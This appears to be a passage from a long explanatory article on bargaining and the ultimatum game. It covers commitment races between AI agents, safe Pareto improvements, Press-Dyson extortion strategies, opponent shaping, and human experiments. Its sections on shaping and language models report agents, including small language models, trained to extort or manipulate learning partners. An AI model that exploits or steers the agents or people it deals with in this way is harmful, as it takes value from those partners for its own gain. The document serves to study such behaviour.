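To calculate f/x, the responder needs to know what the proposer stands to gain. In the earlier rice trade, with limits of $1.00 and $2.00, an offer of $1.10 gives the buyer 90 cents of the surplus and the seller 10. The seller should accept with a probability just under 5/9. But if the buyer's limit were $1.20, the same offer would split the surplus equally and the seller should always accept.

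A seller that can't tell the two buyers apart has to treat them alike. If it always accepts $1.10, the first buyer has no reason to offer the fair $1.50. If it accepts $1.10 only 5/9 of the time, the first buyer gains nothing by pretending to be the second, but the seller loses 4/9 of its fair deals with the second. The arithmetic is the same as before, with the second buyer replacing the stubborn proposer, except that the refused buyers have now made fair offers. Refusing raises the seller's average profit if more than 10% of buyers are of the first kind.

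Disagreement about fairness causes a similar loss, even when everyone knows the payoffs. In the earlier conflict between the Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash solutions, the responder wanted 5 and refused outright an offer of about 3.3. With the probabilistic rule, it accepts that offer just under 75% of the time, so the proposer averages almost 5 and the responder about 2.5.

The rule handles smaller disagreements well, since a responder that wants 5 accepts an offer of 4.5 about 91% of the time. But two agents with a lasting disagreement will keep losing deals. An agent that adjusted to its partner's standard would end these losses but would be easier to exploit, as with the trained agents that could switch between standards.

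### Proposers that commit first

The probabilistic rule deters greed by changing what a proposer expects to earn, so it has no effect on a proposer that fixed its offer without considering the responder. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagines a proposer that locked in an offer of 20% before it knew whom it would face. Neither the published odds nor a refusal can change that offer.

Whether such a proposer profits depends on the responders it meets. Suppose it always demands 9. A fraction k of responders are pliable, and the rest use the probabilistic rule. The proposer earns 9 from each pliable responder and an average of just under 5 from each of the others, or about 5 + 4k overall. Equal offers would earn it 5. Even a small fraction of pliable responders therefore makes demanding 9 more profitable than offering an equal split, because the rule sets the acceptance probability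 only just low enough to deter a proposer that is certain the responder uses the rule.

Firm refusal is a stronger deterrent. If a fraction k of responders are pliable and the rest are firm, the greedy proposer averages 9k, so greed is worthwhile only if k is more than 5/9. Responders that randomise can restore the deterrent by refusing more often. If 20% of responders are pliable, the others must accept 9:1 less than 44% of the time to deter greed. A comment on the 2013 post makes the same point about the descending lists, which must be steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't tempt everyone else to skew their idea of fairness.

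In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents that choose purely by expected consequences have an incentive to commit as early as possible, because others then have to respond to their commitments.

Anthony DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that committing to fairness doesn't solve this problem. He considers a policy of demanding a fair share and refusing offers in proportion to their unfairness. He argues that this policy would settle bargaining in general only if nearly all capable agents adopted it or their partners chose the best response to it, and he sees no strong reason to expect either.

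The fair agent doesn't choose its policy as a best response to its partner's, because that would make it easy to exploit. A greedy agent can reason the same way. If it believes that most partners yield to a demand that can't change, it will make a large demand and stick to it whatever its partner's policy is. This resembles the game of *Chicken*, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

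DiGiovanni also doubts that capable agents will all converge on the fair policy. The best way to bargain depends on the partners an agent expects, and agents with different histories will expect different partners. Even two agents that share a theory of rational choice could model the situation differently.

He makes a related objection to Yudkowsky's descending lists. An agent might be confident that its opponent would back down without the procedure. If the agent joins, the opponent knows that a clash will be less damaging and might demand more, so the agent stays out. The opponent could promise not to demand more, but the agent would then have to verify what the opponent would have demanded without the procedure, which is difficult.

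Yudkowsky's reply appears in the comments on Soto (2024), *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. An *updateless* agent follows the policy that looked best before it received any information about its situation. Yudkowsky argues that learning something can't normally harm such an agent, because it reacts as its earlier self would have wanted. In the ultimatum game, it could accept a 9:1 split with the same probability whether or not the proposer had committed in advance, so the proposer would gain nothing by committing early.

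Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn, but replies that their policies still depend on their initial beliefs. Taking account of a partner's commitment avoids a damaging clash with some partners but exposes the agent to exploitation by others. An agent has to decide in advance which risk is greater, and two agents with different beliefs can end up making incompatible demands. Soto does not expect greater intelligence to remove the problem, just as getting better at Go makes most opponents easier for a player to beat, but not a copy of itself.

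*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that agents needn't rush to commit, because they can think for as long as they like before they read each other's commitments. Its author later acknowledged that the argument doesn't explain why an agent wouldn't make an exception for a partner that had already made itself unable to back down, and that this flaw may be fatal.

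The symmetry argument shows that a policy of refusal can't guarantee fair offers, but not that greedy demands are profitable. Two agents that each demand 5 can make a deal, while two that each demand 9 get nothing. DiGiovanni expects greedy demands to be uncommon because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones, but he claims that some agents could still have beliefs or goals that make greedy demands look worth the risk.

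More recent work covers ways to limit the damage when demands clash. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If it takes time to verify a commitment, both might lock in their demands before either sees what the other has done. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the two clashed, but the other could exploit that promise by demanding more.

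The agenda instead proposes *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates the idea with two programs that must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one program and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they choose different slots, both get 0, which might happen if each insists on its favourite because it expects the other to yield. They could avoid this by including a clause that moves them to the third slot if their choices clash.

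DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each agent prefers to include some clause of this kind, even though it might worry that the clause weakens its bargaining position. The main assumption is that partners won't punish an agent for being willing to renegotiate. Under similar assumptions, each agent can secure at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which is 1 in the meeting example.

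That guarantee doesn't help the responder when the parties are only dividing a sum of 10. A 10:0 split is efficient, so the responder's lowest efficient payoff is 0, the same as it gets from refusing. The method is more useful when a breakdown is worse than giving in completely, as it can be in a war.

### Refusing to protect a reputation

When the same parties bargain repeatedly, refusing a profitable offer can benefit the responder even without an advance commitment to refuse. If the responder accepts a bad offer, the proposer infers that the responder is weak and makes worse offers later. *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2025) models this as an infinite series of rounds in which a proposer and a "vetoer" bargain over a new deal each time. If the vetoer rejects an offer, both get 0 for that round.

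The vetoer's limit, the smallest offer it prefers to no deal, is low, medium or high. The proposer doesn't know this limit, and the vetoer doesn't know how much a deal is worth to the proposer. Hwang calls a low opening offer *brinkmanship* because the proposer risks losing the round in order to find out whether the vetoer is weak.

Suppose the possible limits are 1, 3 and 5, and a deal is equally likely to be worth 2 or 10 to the proposer. The vetoer values each round 0.6 times as much as the one before. If a vetoer with a limit of 1 accepts an opening offer below 5, the proposer infers that limit and offers 1 in every later round. The vetoer gains nothing from those deals.

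If the vetoer refuses, the proposer concludes that the vetoer's limit is higher. A proposer for whom a deal is worth 10 then offers 5 in every later round, which gives the vetoer a gain of 4 each time. Together, the later rounds count as much as 1.5 rounds today (0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + ...). There is a one-in-two chance that a deal is worth 10 to the proposer, so refusing is worth 0.5 × 4 × 1.5 = 3. The vetoer therefore accepts only if it gains at least 3 immediately, which takes an offer of at least 4, whereas in a single round it would have accepted 1.

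A more patient vetoer needs more compensation. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the later rounds together count as much as nine rounds today, and refusing is worth 18. The opening offer would have to be 19, but vetoers of every type accept 5, so they would all accept 19 and the proposer would learn nothing. In the model, brinkmanship requires a proposer that can compensate a weak vetoer for revealing itself. Hwang uses this to explain why brinkmanship so often fails. The proposer must also be willing to take enough risk, because a sufficiently cautious one makes offers that it is sure a vetoer will accept.

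A refusal here is credible, unlike the threat to refuse in a single ultimatum game. The weak vetoer does better by refusing an offer of 3 because its refusal improves later offers.

Hwang also considers a vetoer that announces a threshold before bargaining begins and automatically rejects anything below it. The vetoer can abandon the threshold later but can't replace it with a lower one. For example, a trade union might refuse to discuss any wage below $10 an hour and give its negotiator no authority to consider less. If the negotiator came back with a threshold of $9, the firm would conclude that this threshold could change too.

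When the proposer can probably meet a high threshold, weak and strong vetoers can all set the same threshold and keep to it, so the proposer never learns which vetoers are weak. The drawback is that a proposer who values a deal at only 2 can't meet a threshold of 5, even if the vetoer's limit is 1 and both sides would gain from a deal at 1.5.

A reputation is worth protecting only while there are deals to come. Hwang describes an earlier model by Schmidt (1993), in which a buyer makes repeated offers to a seller whose cost is private. A seller with a low cost avoids revealing it until near the end of the game.

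### A single offer between strangers

In a one-shot anonymous game, the proposer can't see the responder's policy or record, so it can only go by what it believes about responders in general. Suppose a fraction r of them refuse anything below 5 and the rest accept any offer. Offering 1 earns the proposer 9(1 − r) on average, and offering 5 earns it 5. A proposer that knows r therefore makes fair offers when r is above 4/9.

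The pliable responders then also receive 5, without refusing anything. If too few responders are firm, the proposer offers 1, and each firm responder loses 1 by turning it down. In a large population, one responder's choice hardly changes r, so a responder that cares only about its own money should accept any offer. It would be better off if most others refused low offers, but it has no reason to give up money by refusing them itself.

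## Simulated and learning agents

A responder that accepts every offer is pliable because someone gave it that rule. An agent that meets the same partner many times can become just as pliable by learning which of its actions yield the highest payoff while treating the partner's behaviour as fixed. Researchers have been building partners that exploit such learners for more than twenty years, first with short programs and recently with language models.

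### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) used the game's conventional payoffs. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The same two players repeat the game indefinitely, and each player's score is their average payoff per round.

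Press and Dyson proved that one player, X, can force a linear relation between the two averages, whatever the other player, Y, does. X only has to remember the previous round and cooperate with a fixed probability after each of its four possible outcomes. In an *extortion strategy*, the relation is

X's average − 1 = χ × (Y's average − 1)

where χ is the *extortion factor*. Mutual defection pays 1, which acts as the disagreement payoff, so X's gain from cooperation is always χ times Y's gain.

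One strategy with a factor of 3 cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after X alone cooperated, 7/26 after Y alone cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. If Y always defects, X soon stops cooperating for good and both average 1. Y can do better than that, but each extra point for Y brings three for X. Y's best reply is to cooperate in every round. X then cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds and defects in the other 4/11, which gives these averages:

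- X gets (7/11 × 3) + (4/11 × 5) = 41/11, or about 3.73.
- Y gets (7/11 × 3) + (4/11 × 0) = 21/11, or about 1.91.

The gains over mutual defection are 30/11 and 10/11, a ratio of 3:1.

This outcome is Pareto-efficient. Since Y always cooperates, the payoffs in every round are either (3, 3) or (5, 0), so the averages lie on the straight line between them. On that line, three times X's average plus twice Y's average equals 15, and here 123/11 + 42/11 = 15. The line is part of the *Pareto frontier*, the set of all Pareto-efficient outcomes, so no mix of rounds could give Y more without giving X less. Both players would therefore pass a test for Pareto efficiency.

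An efficiency score would be slightly lower, because a (5, 0) round has a smaller total payoff than a (3, 3) round. The table applies Press and Dyson's formulas to several extortion factors, with Y always cooperating.

| Extortion factor | X's average | Y's average | X's surplus share | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 75% | 91% |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 83% | 88% |
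| Approaching infinity | 4.33 | 1 | 100% | 83% |

Even if X took the whole surplus, the score would fall only to 83%. X must leave Y a little of it, because otherwise Y would gain nothing by cooperating.

Resistance reduces efficiency far more than extortion does. Tit-for-tat, a strategy of this family with a factor of 1, keeps the two players' averages equal in the long run. The extortion strategy keeps X's gain at three times Y's, and the averages can then be equal only if both gains are zero. Tit-for-tat and the extortion strategy therefore end up defecting forever, with an efficiency score of 0%, as do two extortion strategies.

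Y can give in without being simple-minded. Press and Dyson simulated a Y that kept making small changes to its strategy that each raised its own average score, against an X with a factor of 5. X reached its maximum of 3.94 in all ten runs, which varied how easily Y could change each part of its strategy, though they did not prove that this always happens. They also proved that a longer memory gives Y no advantage, because any strategy that uses one gives X the same score as some strategy with X's shorter memory.

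If Y realises that X might change its strategy, Y can instead refuse to cooperate, reducing both players' scores in the hope that X will lower its factor. Press and Dyson describe this version as an ultimatum game. If X's strategy is fixed, however, refusing achieves nothing. As with a single offer, refusal is worthwhile only if enough of the greedy parties adapt.

The original proof covers endless games in which later rounds count as much as early ones. In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, Dimou and McAvoy (2025) describe the theory as still incomplete for some extensions, including games in which later payoffs count for less. But extortion programs have worked in finite games against people. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, over half of the extortion programs finished with more than mutual cooperation pays.

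### Bullies and threats

A simpler way to exploit a learner is to pick one action and never change it. Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, call this strategy *Bully*. Bully chooses the action that gives it the highest payoff when the partner makes its best reply. In the ultimatum game, Bully would offer 1 and keep 9.

Littman and Stone tested Bully against *Q-learning*, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each action pays and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. In their game of Chicken, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 1 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. Bully never swerves, so the learner does best by swerving. Over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds, Bully averaged 3.375. The learner's occasional random actions kept Bully's average below 3.5 and left the learner with an average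 of about 1.48. The outcome they settled on, (3.5, 1.5), is Pareto-efficient because every other outcome pays Bully less.

Bully does badly in the prisoner's dilemma, averaging only about 1.2, because it always defects and the best reply to that is to defect. To exploit a learner in this game, an agent has to reward cooperation some of the time, as the extortion strategies do.

Littman and Stone's other strategy, *Godfather*, makes a fairer offer and backs it with a threat. It picks a pair of actions that gives both players more than either could guarantee alone, and plays its action in the pair as long as the partner does the same. If the partner deviates, Godfather plays the action that limits the partner to its guaranteed minimum. In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather is equivalent to tit-for-tat.

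Godfather averaged about 2.95 in both games with a learner that could remember its own last action, close to the 3 that each player gets from mutual cooperation. With a learner that had no memory, it averaged only 1.38 in the prisoner's dilemma, because that learner couldn't connect the punishment with what it had done. A threat protects an agent only if the partner can learn from it. In Chicken, Bully scored higher than Godfather against the same learners, so a developer who looked only at scores against them would choose Bully. But two Bullies would crash in every round and get 1 each.

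Punishment can also lower the payoff of the agent that carries it out. To punish a driver who won't swerve, Godfather has to stop swerving too, and both then get 1 until the other driver gives way. Cooper, Lee and colleagues look for punishments that are severe enough to deter the other player but reduce the punisher's own payoff as little as possible in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*.

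Leading a learner can also help both sides. In a coordination game where both players do best by cooperating but defecting is safer, two memoryless Q-learners averaged 1.43 each. Bully, which always cooperates in this game, averaged 2.85 with the same kind of learner. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* develops a similar idea for unfamiliar partners, and its method also relies on the partner responding predictably to incentives. The agent first imitates other members of the partner's population until play approaches a Pareto-efficient outcome, then commits to a "coercive" strategy. A partner that learns well will either stay with that outcome or move to a better one.

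### Learning to steer a partner that learns

Bully's designers programmed in how learners respond. In *opponent shaping*, an agent instead learns how to steer a partner's learning. The best-known early method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), from 2018.

An ordinary learner adjusts its policy to raise its own payoff, assuming that its partner's policy stays the same. If θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two policies and V₁ for the first agent's payoff, the learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change it expects its partner to make next. That change depends on θ₁, because the partner is learning from the agent's behaviour. The agent can therefore gain by making it rewarding for its partner to learn behaviour that benefits the agent.

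Two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two ordinary learners end up defecting. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the two agents cooperated when each simulated only a few steps of its partner's learning, but both earned little when each simulated many. With many steps, each agent had learned to extort rather than to defect unconditionally, and the two policies clashed. When the researchers froze a policy trained with 20 steps and paired it with a new ordinary learner, the policy extorted the learner.

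LOLA has to know how its partner learns. Later methods drop this requirement by letting an agent play through many of its partner's updates and rewarding it for the total. Meulemans and colleagues trained agents in this way and found that the result depended on who else was in the group:

| Training partners | Result in the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learners only | The shaping agent extorts them |
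| Shaping agents only | Mutual defection |
| Both kinds | Shaping agents cooperate with one another and extort ordinary learners |

Ordinary learners give a shaping agent a reason to move from defection to extortion. Other shaping agents resist extortion, which gives the agent a reason to move on to cooperation. In the mixed group, the agents had to infer from a partner's play which kind it was. They extorted partners that couldn't resist and treated the others fairly, much like the extracting agent that offers 5 only to responders that would refuse less.

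In a more complex game, two players pick apples, which grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. They can also "zap" each other, which freezes the victim for a while. Meulemans and colleagues' agent exploited its ordinary partner by teaching it to zap less and do more of the cleaning. The partner still earned more than it did with agents trained by rival methods, because there were more apples. A comparison with those rival agents would therefore show a Pareto improvement, but not who did the cleaning.

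These partners learned by updating their policies after each batch of games. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, showed that an agent can also be exploited if it adapts within a single game, without further training. They first trained an agent on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against randomly generated strategies. It learned to infer each partner's strategy from the early rounds and switch to the best reply. They then stopped training this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the first and took the larger share of the payoffs.

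When Weis and colleagues trained two of these extorting agents against each other, both moved towards cooperation. Agents trained from the start against a mixture of learners and random strategies also ended up cooperating. But if the researchers told the agents each partner's identity or strategy, or removed the random strategies, both defected. Adapting to a partner thus made an agent vulnerable, but when both agents were vulnerable in this way, they learned to cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma is an easy case because the best outcome for the pair also gives both agents the same payoff.

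### Shaping language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) extended these methods to language models. They trained two copies of a small model, gemma-2-2b, to play repeated two-action games. Both copies were ordinary learners in the baseline, while one was a *shaper* in the main experiment.

The learner saw only the previous round and updated its policy after every 20 rounds. The shaper also saw a running tally of all earlier outcomes, and it updated only after the learner had trained five times. Its reward therefore included whatever it gained by changing the learner's later behaviour. Giving an ordinary learner a tally within each 20-round game did not have the same effect.

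| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper and learner | Total without and with a shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 and 1.01 | 4.00 and 3.99 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 and 0.10 | 2.00 and 4.06 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 and 3.96 | 2.60 and 7.92 |

Chicken shows the difference between efficiency and division most clearly. In this version, a driver who swerves alone gets 1 and the other gets 3, while each gets −5 if they crash. Without a shaper, every run settled on one driver swerving, and each driver averaged 2 over ten runs. With a shaper, the learner was always the one to swerve. The total hardly changed, so an efficiency score would not show that the shaper had taken control of the division.

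In the prisoner's dilemma, exploitation would raise the score. A lone defector here gets 4 instead of 5, and the other payoffs are unchanged. Two ordinary learners defected and realised none of the surplus. When a shaper replaced one of them, the pair realised about half of it, but the remaining learner's payoff fell from 1 to 0.10. This outcome is also on the Pareto frontier, within the margin of error, since a partner that always cooperates gets 0.12 when the shaper averages 3.96.

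The learner could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so it had not found its best reply. An extortion strategy in Press and Dyson's sense couldn't earn more than about 3.67 from a partner that had found its best reply. The shaper started by cooperating often, then cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally reduced its cooperation again. Learners that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time all ended up earning less than 0.1 per round.

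What a shaper does to its partner depends on what the shaper is rewarded for. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag, but hunting hare is safer. Ordinary learners settled for hare in 90% of runs. The shaper led its partner to the stag every time, because this was also the best outcome for the shaper. When researchers gave a shaper in the prisoner's dilemma 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, it taught its partner to cooperate and cooperated too.

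A two-billion-parameter model that answers with a single letter does not represent modern negotiating agents well. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that larger models, or models that can talk to each other, might behave differently. Other work suggests that some language models are less pliable. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament with 240 classical strategies. The models did about as well as the best strategies, and sometimes better. They tended to start by cooperating, retaliate against defection and forgive afterwards.

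The models also adapted quickly when an opponent changed its strategy mid-game. This helps against classical strategies, but Weis and colleagues found that a partner could be trained to exploit this kind of adaptation. A good tournament result therefore doesn't show that a model is safe from such a partner.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* shows that agents in social dilemmas can protect themselves against exploitation and still cooperate. Standard reinforcement learning made several families of language models greedy. The researchers then used Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method, to train agents that cooperated with cooperators and punished defectors. These agents resisted even opponents trained specifically to exploit them. They also guided those opponents towards outcomes that were good for both, which the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did not do.

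### The price of flexibility

That result is harder to reproduce when two agents disagree about what to cooperate on. Stastny and colleagues ran experiments comparing games with one obvious cooperative outcome to games with several.

The first group consisted of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 for each coin it picks up, of either colour, and loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of its colour. Both do best if each leaves the other's coins alone.

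The second group consisted of two bargaining games. In an asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the players get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 and 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Both matching outcomes are Pareto-efficient, but Bach has the larger total and Stravinsky is more equal. In an asymmetric Coin Game, the players can collect some coins alone and others only by stepping on them together, which benefits one player more than the other. Always sharing the joint coins gives the largest total, but the outcome is more equal if the player who benefits less sometimes gets to take a coin of its own.

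Stastny and colleagues trained two types of agent on these games. One used LOLA, and the other used a more elaborate form of tit-for-tat. The tit-for-tat agents learn one policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that punishes, and they switch to the punishing policy when they detect defection. Some of them maximised the total payoff, while others maximised the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality.

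Both types usually cooperated in self-play, and in the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game they also cooperated in cross-play. The breakdowns described earlier between agents with different standards of fairness occurred in the bargaining games. LOLA agents had this problem in Bach or Stravinsky even though no one had given them a welfare function, because different training runs settled on different concerts.

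The tit-for-tat agents failed in two ways. In Bach or Stravinsky, they didn't treat the other choice as defection, so each kept going to its own concert and both got nothing. In the asymmetric Coin Game, they sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues then gave the tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. If the agent notices its partner following a different function from the set, it picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of its functions. In one version of the asymmetric Coin Game, two agents with clashing functions scored 0.12, where 1 is the best possible result under at least one function. The score rose to 0.69 when only the second agent accepted both functions, and to 0.91 when only the first agent or both agents did.

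With the roles reversed, the clashing agents scored 0.92 without any flexibility, possibly because each agent's idea of fairness then favoured its partner, so neither took anything the other objected to. Disagreement is harmful when each agent's idea of fairness favours itself.

The random choice explains why a flexible agent ends up following a stubborn partner. Suppose the flexible agent accepts both concerts and its partner accepts only Stravinsky. Whenever the agent picks Bach, the two go to different concerts and the agent picks again. Once it picks Stravinsky, they agree, so it stays. The partner never changes, so the process can stop only at Stravinsky. The agent could delay this by picking Stravinsky only 10% of the time, but it would then need ten picks on average instead of two, and both players would get nothing in the meantime.

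The table shows what the two players get once they have settled. The first player prefers Bach and the second prefers Stravinsky, so each has an incentive to be stubborn. Two flexible agents are equally likely to end up at either concert.

| | Second player insists on Stravinsky | Second player is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| First player insists on Bach | 0 and 0 | 4 and 1 |
| First player is flexible | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1.5 on average |

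Stastny and colleagues point out that making one agent flexible never leaves either player worse off if the partner stays as it is. But a partner that can respond has a reason to become stubborn. Against a flexible partner, insisting raises the first player's payoff from 3 to 4 and the second player's from 1.5 to 2. If both insist, they get nothing, so the choice between insisting and being flexible is itself a game of Chicken.

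Stastny and colleagues also prove a limit on how well agents can do without becoming exploitable. Suppose two agents play their parts of different equilibria. The first player can't get more than 2, its payoff at the Stravinsky concert, because the second insists on Stravinsky, and the second can't get more than 1 because the first insists on Bach. Together they can reach at most (2, 1), a total of 3 when 5 was available. Armstrong's rule would pick this outcome, since it gives each player what the other considers that player's fair share.

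Agents need some way to coordinate even to reach (2, 1). Agents that permanently punish any departure can end up punishing each other for the rest of the game. An agent that does better than the limit against partners with other standards is not playing an equilibrium strategy, so some partner can exploit it. In this example, complete protection means losing at least 40% of the available total whenever the two standards clash.

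### How often agents meet exploiters

A researcher can prove that a policy is exploitable by finding one partner that exploits it. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, because the search may not have been good enough. When Meulemans and colleagues trained an agent with an older shaping method, it defected against ordinary learners and failed to shape them. Their own method produced an agent that extorted the same kind of learner. A researcher who had tried only the older method might have concluded that those learners could not be exploited.

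How much an agent should give up to protect itself from exploiters depends on how common they are, which these experiments can't show. In the Bach or Stravinsky table, suppose a fraction z of the second player's partners insist on Bach and the rest are flexible. The second player averages 2(1 − z) if it insists and z + 1.5(1 − z) if it is flexible, so it does better by insisting only when z is below 1/3. The threshold is the same for the first player.

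In a simulation, the researcher chooses the mix of partners that an agent meets. Weis and colleagues had their agents play half of their games against other learners and half against random strategies, and changing the mix turned cooperation into defection. The exploiters also had unusually good access to their victims. Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper trained for hundreds of cycles against a learner that kept updating its policy on their games. A company that deploys a model with fixed weights doesn't give its trading partners that opportunity, although a partner could still practise on a copy of the model and exploit the way it adapts within a conversation. Estimating how often such exploitation happens would require records of how agents and their partners behave in real negotiations.

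## Experiments with people

Economists have run ultimatum games with people for more than forty years. The participants bring their own ideas of a fair offer, so the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance how many will be greedy, pliable or resistant. The results bear on whether people refuse offers that are lopsided but better than nothing, and whether their refusals, or the prospect of them, lead proposers to offer more.

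### What people offer and refuse

Proposers offer 40–50% of the sum on average, and the equal split is the most common offer, according to Güth and Kocher. Responders accept nearly all offers of this size. They turn down smaller offers more often, and the acceptance rate quickly approaches zero for offers below 20%. In the 1982 experiment, a proposer who offered about a third of the sum had roughly an even chance of being refused, as Gale, Binmore and Samuelson note in *Learning To Be Imperfect* (1995).

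With a sum of 10, that proposer keeps 6.67 half the time and averages 3.33, while an equal split averages almost 5. Güth and Kocher report that, given how often people refuse, proposers earn the most by offering either half or about 40%. Most human proposers would therefore benefit from making fair offers even if they cared only about money.

Most of these experiments use small sums, so refusing an offer of 20% costs the responder little. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, had villagers in north-east India divide sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. Responders refused a given percentage less often as the sum grew, and at the highest stakes they refused almost no offers. People who resist in a laboratory may therefore be pliable when refusing would cost them a lot.

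What counts as a fair offer also depends on how people became proposers. When Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles, people paid about twice as much to be proposers as to be responders. The proposers then offered about a third of the sum, and hardly any split it equally. Proposers who had won their role by doing well in a quiz were also less likely to split the sum equally. Equal splits are most common when the money is a windfall.

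People also do not divide neatly into extracting, yielding and resisting types. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which the same person chose both an offer and a rule for accepting offers. Some people would have refused their own offer, some would have accepted nothing less than it, and some offered more than the minimum they would accept. A person who refuses greedy offers therefore does not necessarily make fair ones.

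### Offers when a refusal is impossible or harmless

In the *dictator game*, the recipient has to take whatever the dictator gives. Engel (2011), in *Dictator Games: A Meta Study*, found that dictators gave away about 28% of the sum on average, and over a third of them gave nothing. Proposers in the ultimatum game offer 40–50%. The difference suggests that part of the typical offer is generosity and that the prospect of a refusal adds roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

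Güth and Kocher object that this comparison changes two things at once. A recipient in the dictator game can't reduce the proposer's payoff and usually can't express disapproval either. They prefer to compare the ultimatum game with the *impunity game*, in which the responder can refuse and the proposer learns of it but still keeps the money. Proposers in impunity games typically choose the division that favours themselves, so disapproval alone evidently does little to raise offers.

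Both games belong to a larger family. Suppose the proposer offers to keep x and give the responder y. If the responder refuses, the proposer still keeps αx and the responder still gets βy, where α and β are between 0 and 1. In the ultimatum game α and β are both 0, while in the impunity game α is 1 and β is 0. A refusal costs the proposer (1 − α)x and the responder (1 − β)y. Güth and Kocher report that the ratio of these losses can be crucial to what proposers offer. In the ultimatum game the ratio is x/y, so refusing a 9:1 split costs the proposer 9 units for each unit the responder loses, but refusing a 6:4 split costs the proposer only 1.5.

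A refusal also has to depend on the offer. In the *Yes-No game*, responders accept or refuse without seeing the offer, so they can't refuse only the greedy offers. In the first laboratory study of this game, responders accepted, and proposers offered less than in the ultimatum game but more than in the dictator game.

Competition between responders also makes refusal less effective. If several responders each set a minimum and the one with the lowest minimum gets the deal, the proposer ends up with considerably more than half, because a responder who holds out for 5 loses the deal to someone who will take less.

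### When proposers can't see refusals

*The Covered Response Ultimatum Game* (Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir, 1999) tested whether responders refuse in order to teach proposers a lesson. The proposer chose between 5:5 and 8:2, and the responder could refuse only the 8:2 split. Each session had eight proposers and eight responders, who played eight rounds and met each partner once. A responder who refused could therefore improve the offers other responders received, but could never get a better offer from the same proposer.

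The 192 participants were in Bonn and Jerusalem. In six sessions, proposers learned the response to each offer immediately, while in the other six they learned only their total earnings, after the last round.

On average across sessions, responders refused 22.5% of the 8:2 offers when their refusals were hidden and 40.6% when proposers could see them. This difference is borderline significant (p = 0.051). But the timing fits the idea that responders were trying to influence later offers, because the gap almost disappeared in the last two rounds, when hardly anyone was left to benefit.

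The visible refusals did influence proposers. After a refusal, proposers switched to an equal offer 44.3% of the time, compared with 11.4% after an acceptance, and switching was more common after a refusal in all six sessions. But the effect often wore off, since proposers followed 46% of equal offers with an 8:2 offer in the next round.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much a refusal benefits other responders. It raises the chance that the next offer is equal by about 33 percentage points, and an equal offer is worth 3 more than an accepted 8:2 offer, so the next responder gains about 1 on average. Some of the effect carries over to later rounds, which brings the total gain to about 1.7 if everyone else accepts and the game goes on long enough. The responder who refuses gives up 2, so an isolated refusal still slightly reduces responders' combined earnings.

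Refusing most of the lopsided offers had a larger effect. The table gives payoffs and efficiency scores, calculated from the rates that Abbink and colleagues published, for the six sessions with visible refusals.

| 8:2 offers refused | Offers that were equal | Proposers' average | Responders' average | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 6.72 | 2.50 | 92% |
| 20% | 22% | 6.09 | 2.34 | 84% |
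| 40% | 22% | 4.84 | 2.03 | 69% |
| 43% | 28% | 4.66 | 2.22 | 69% |
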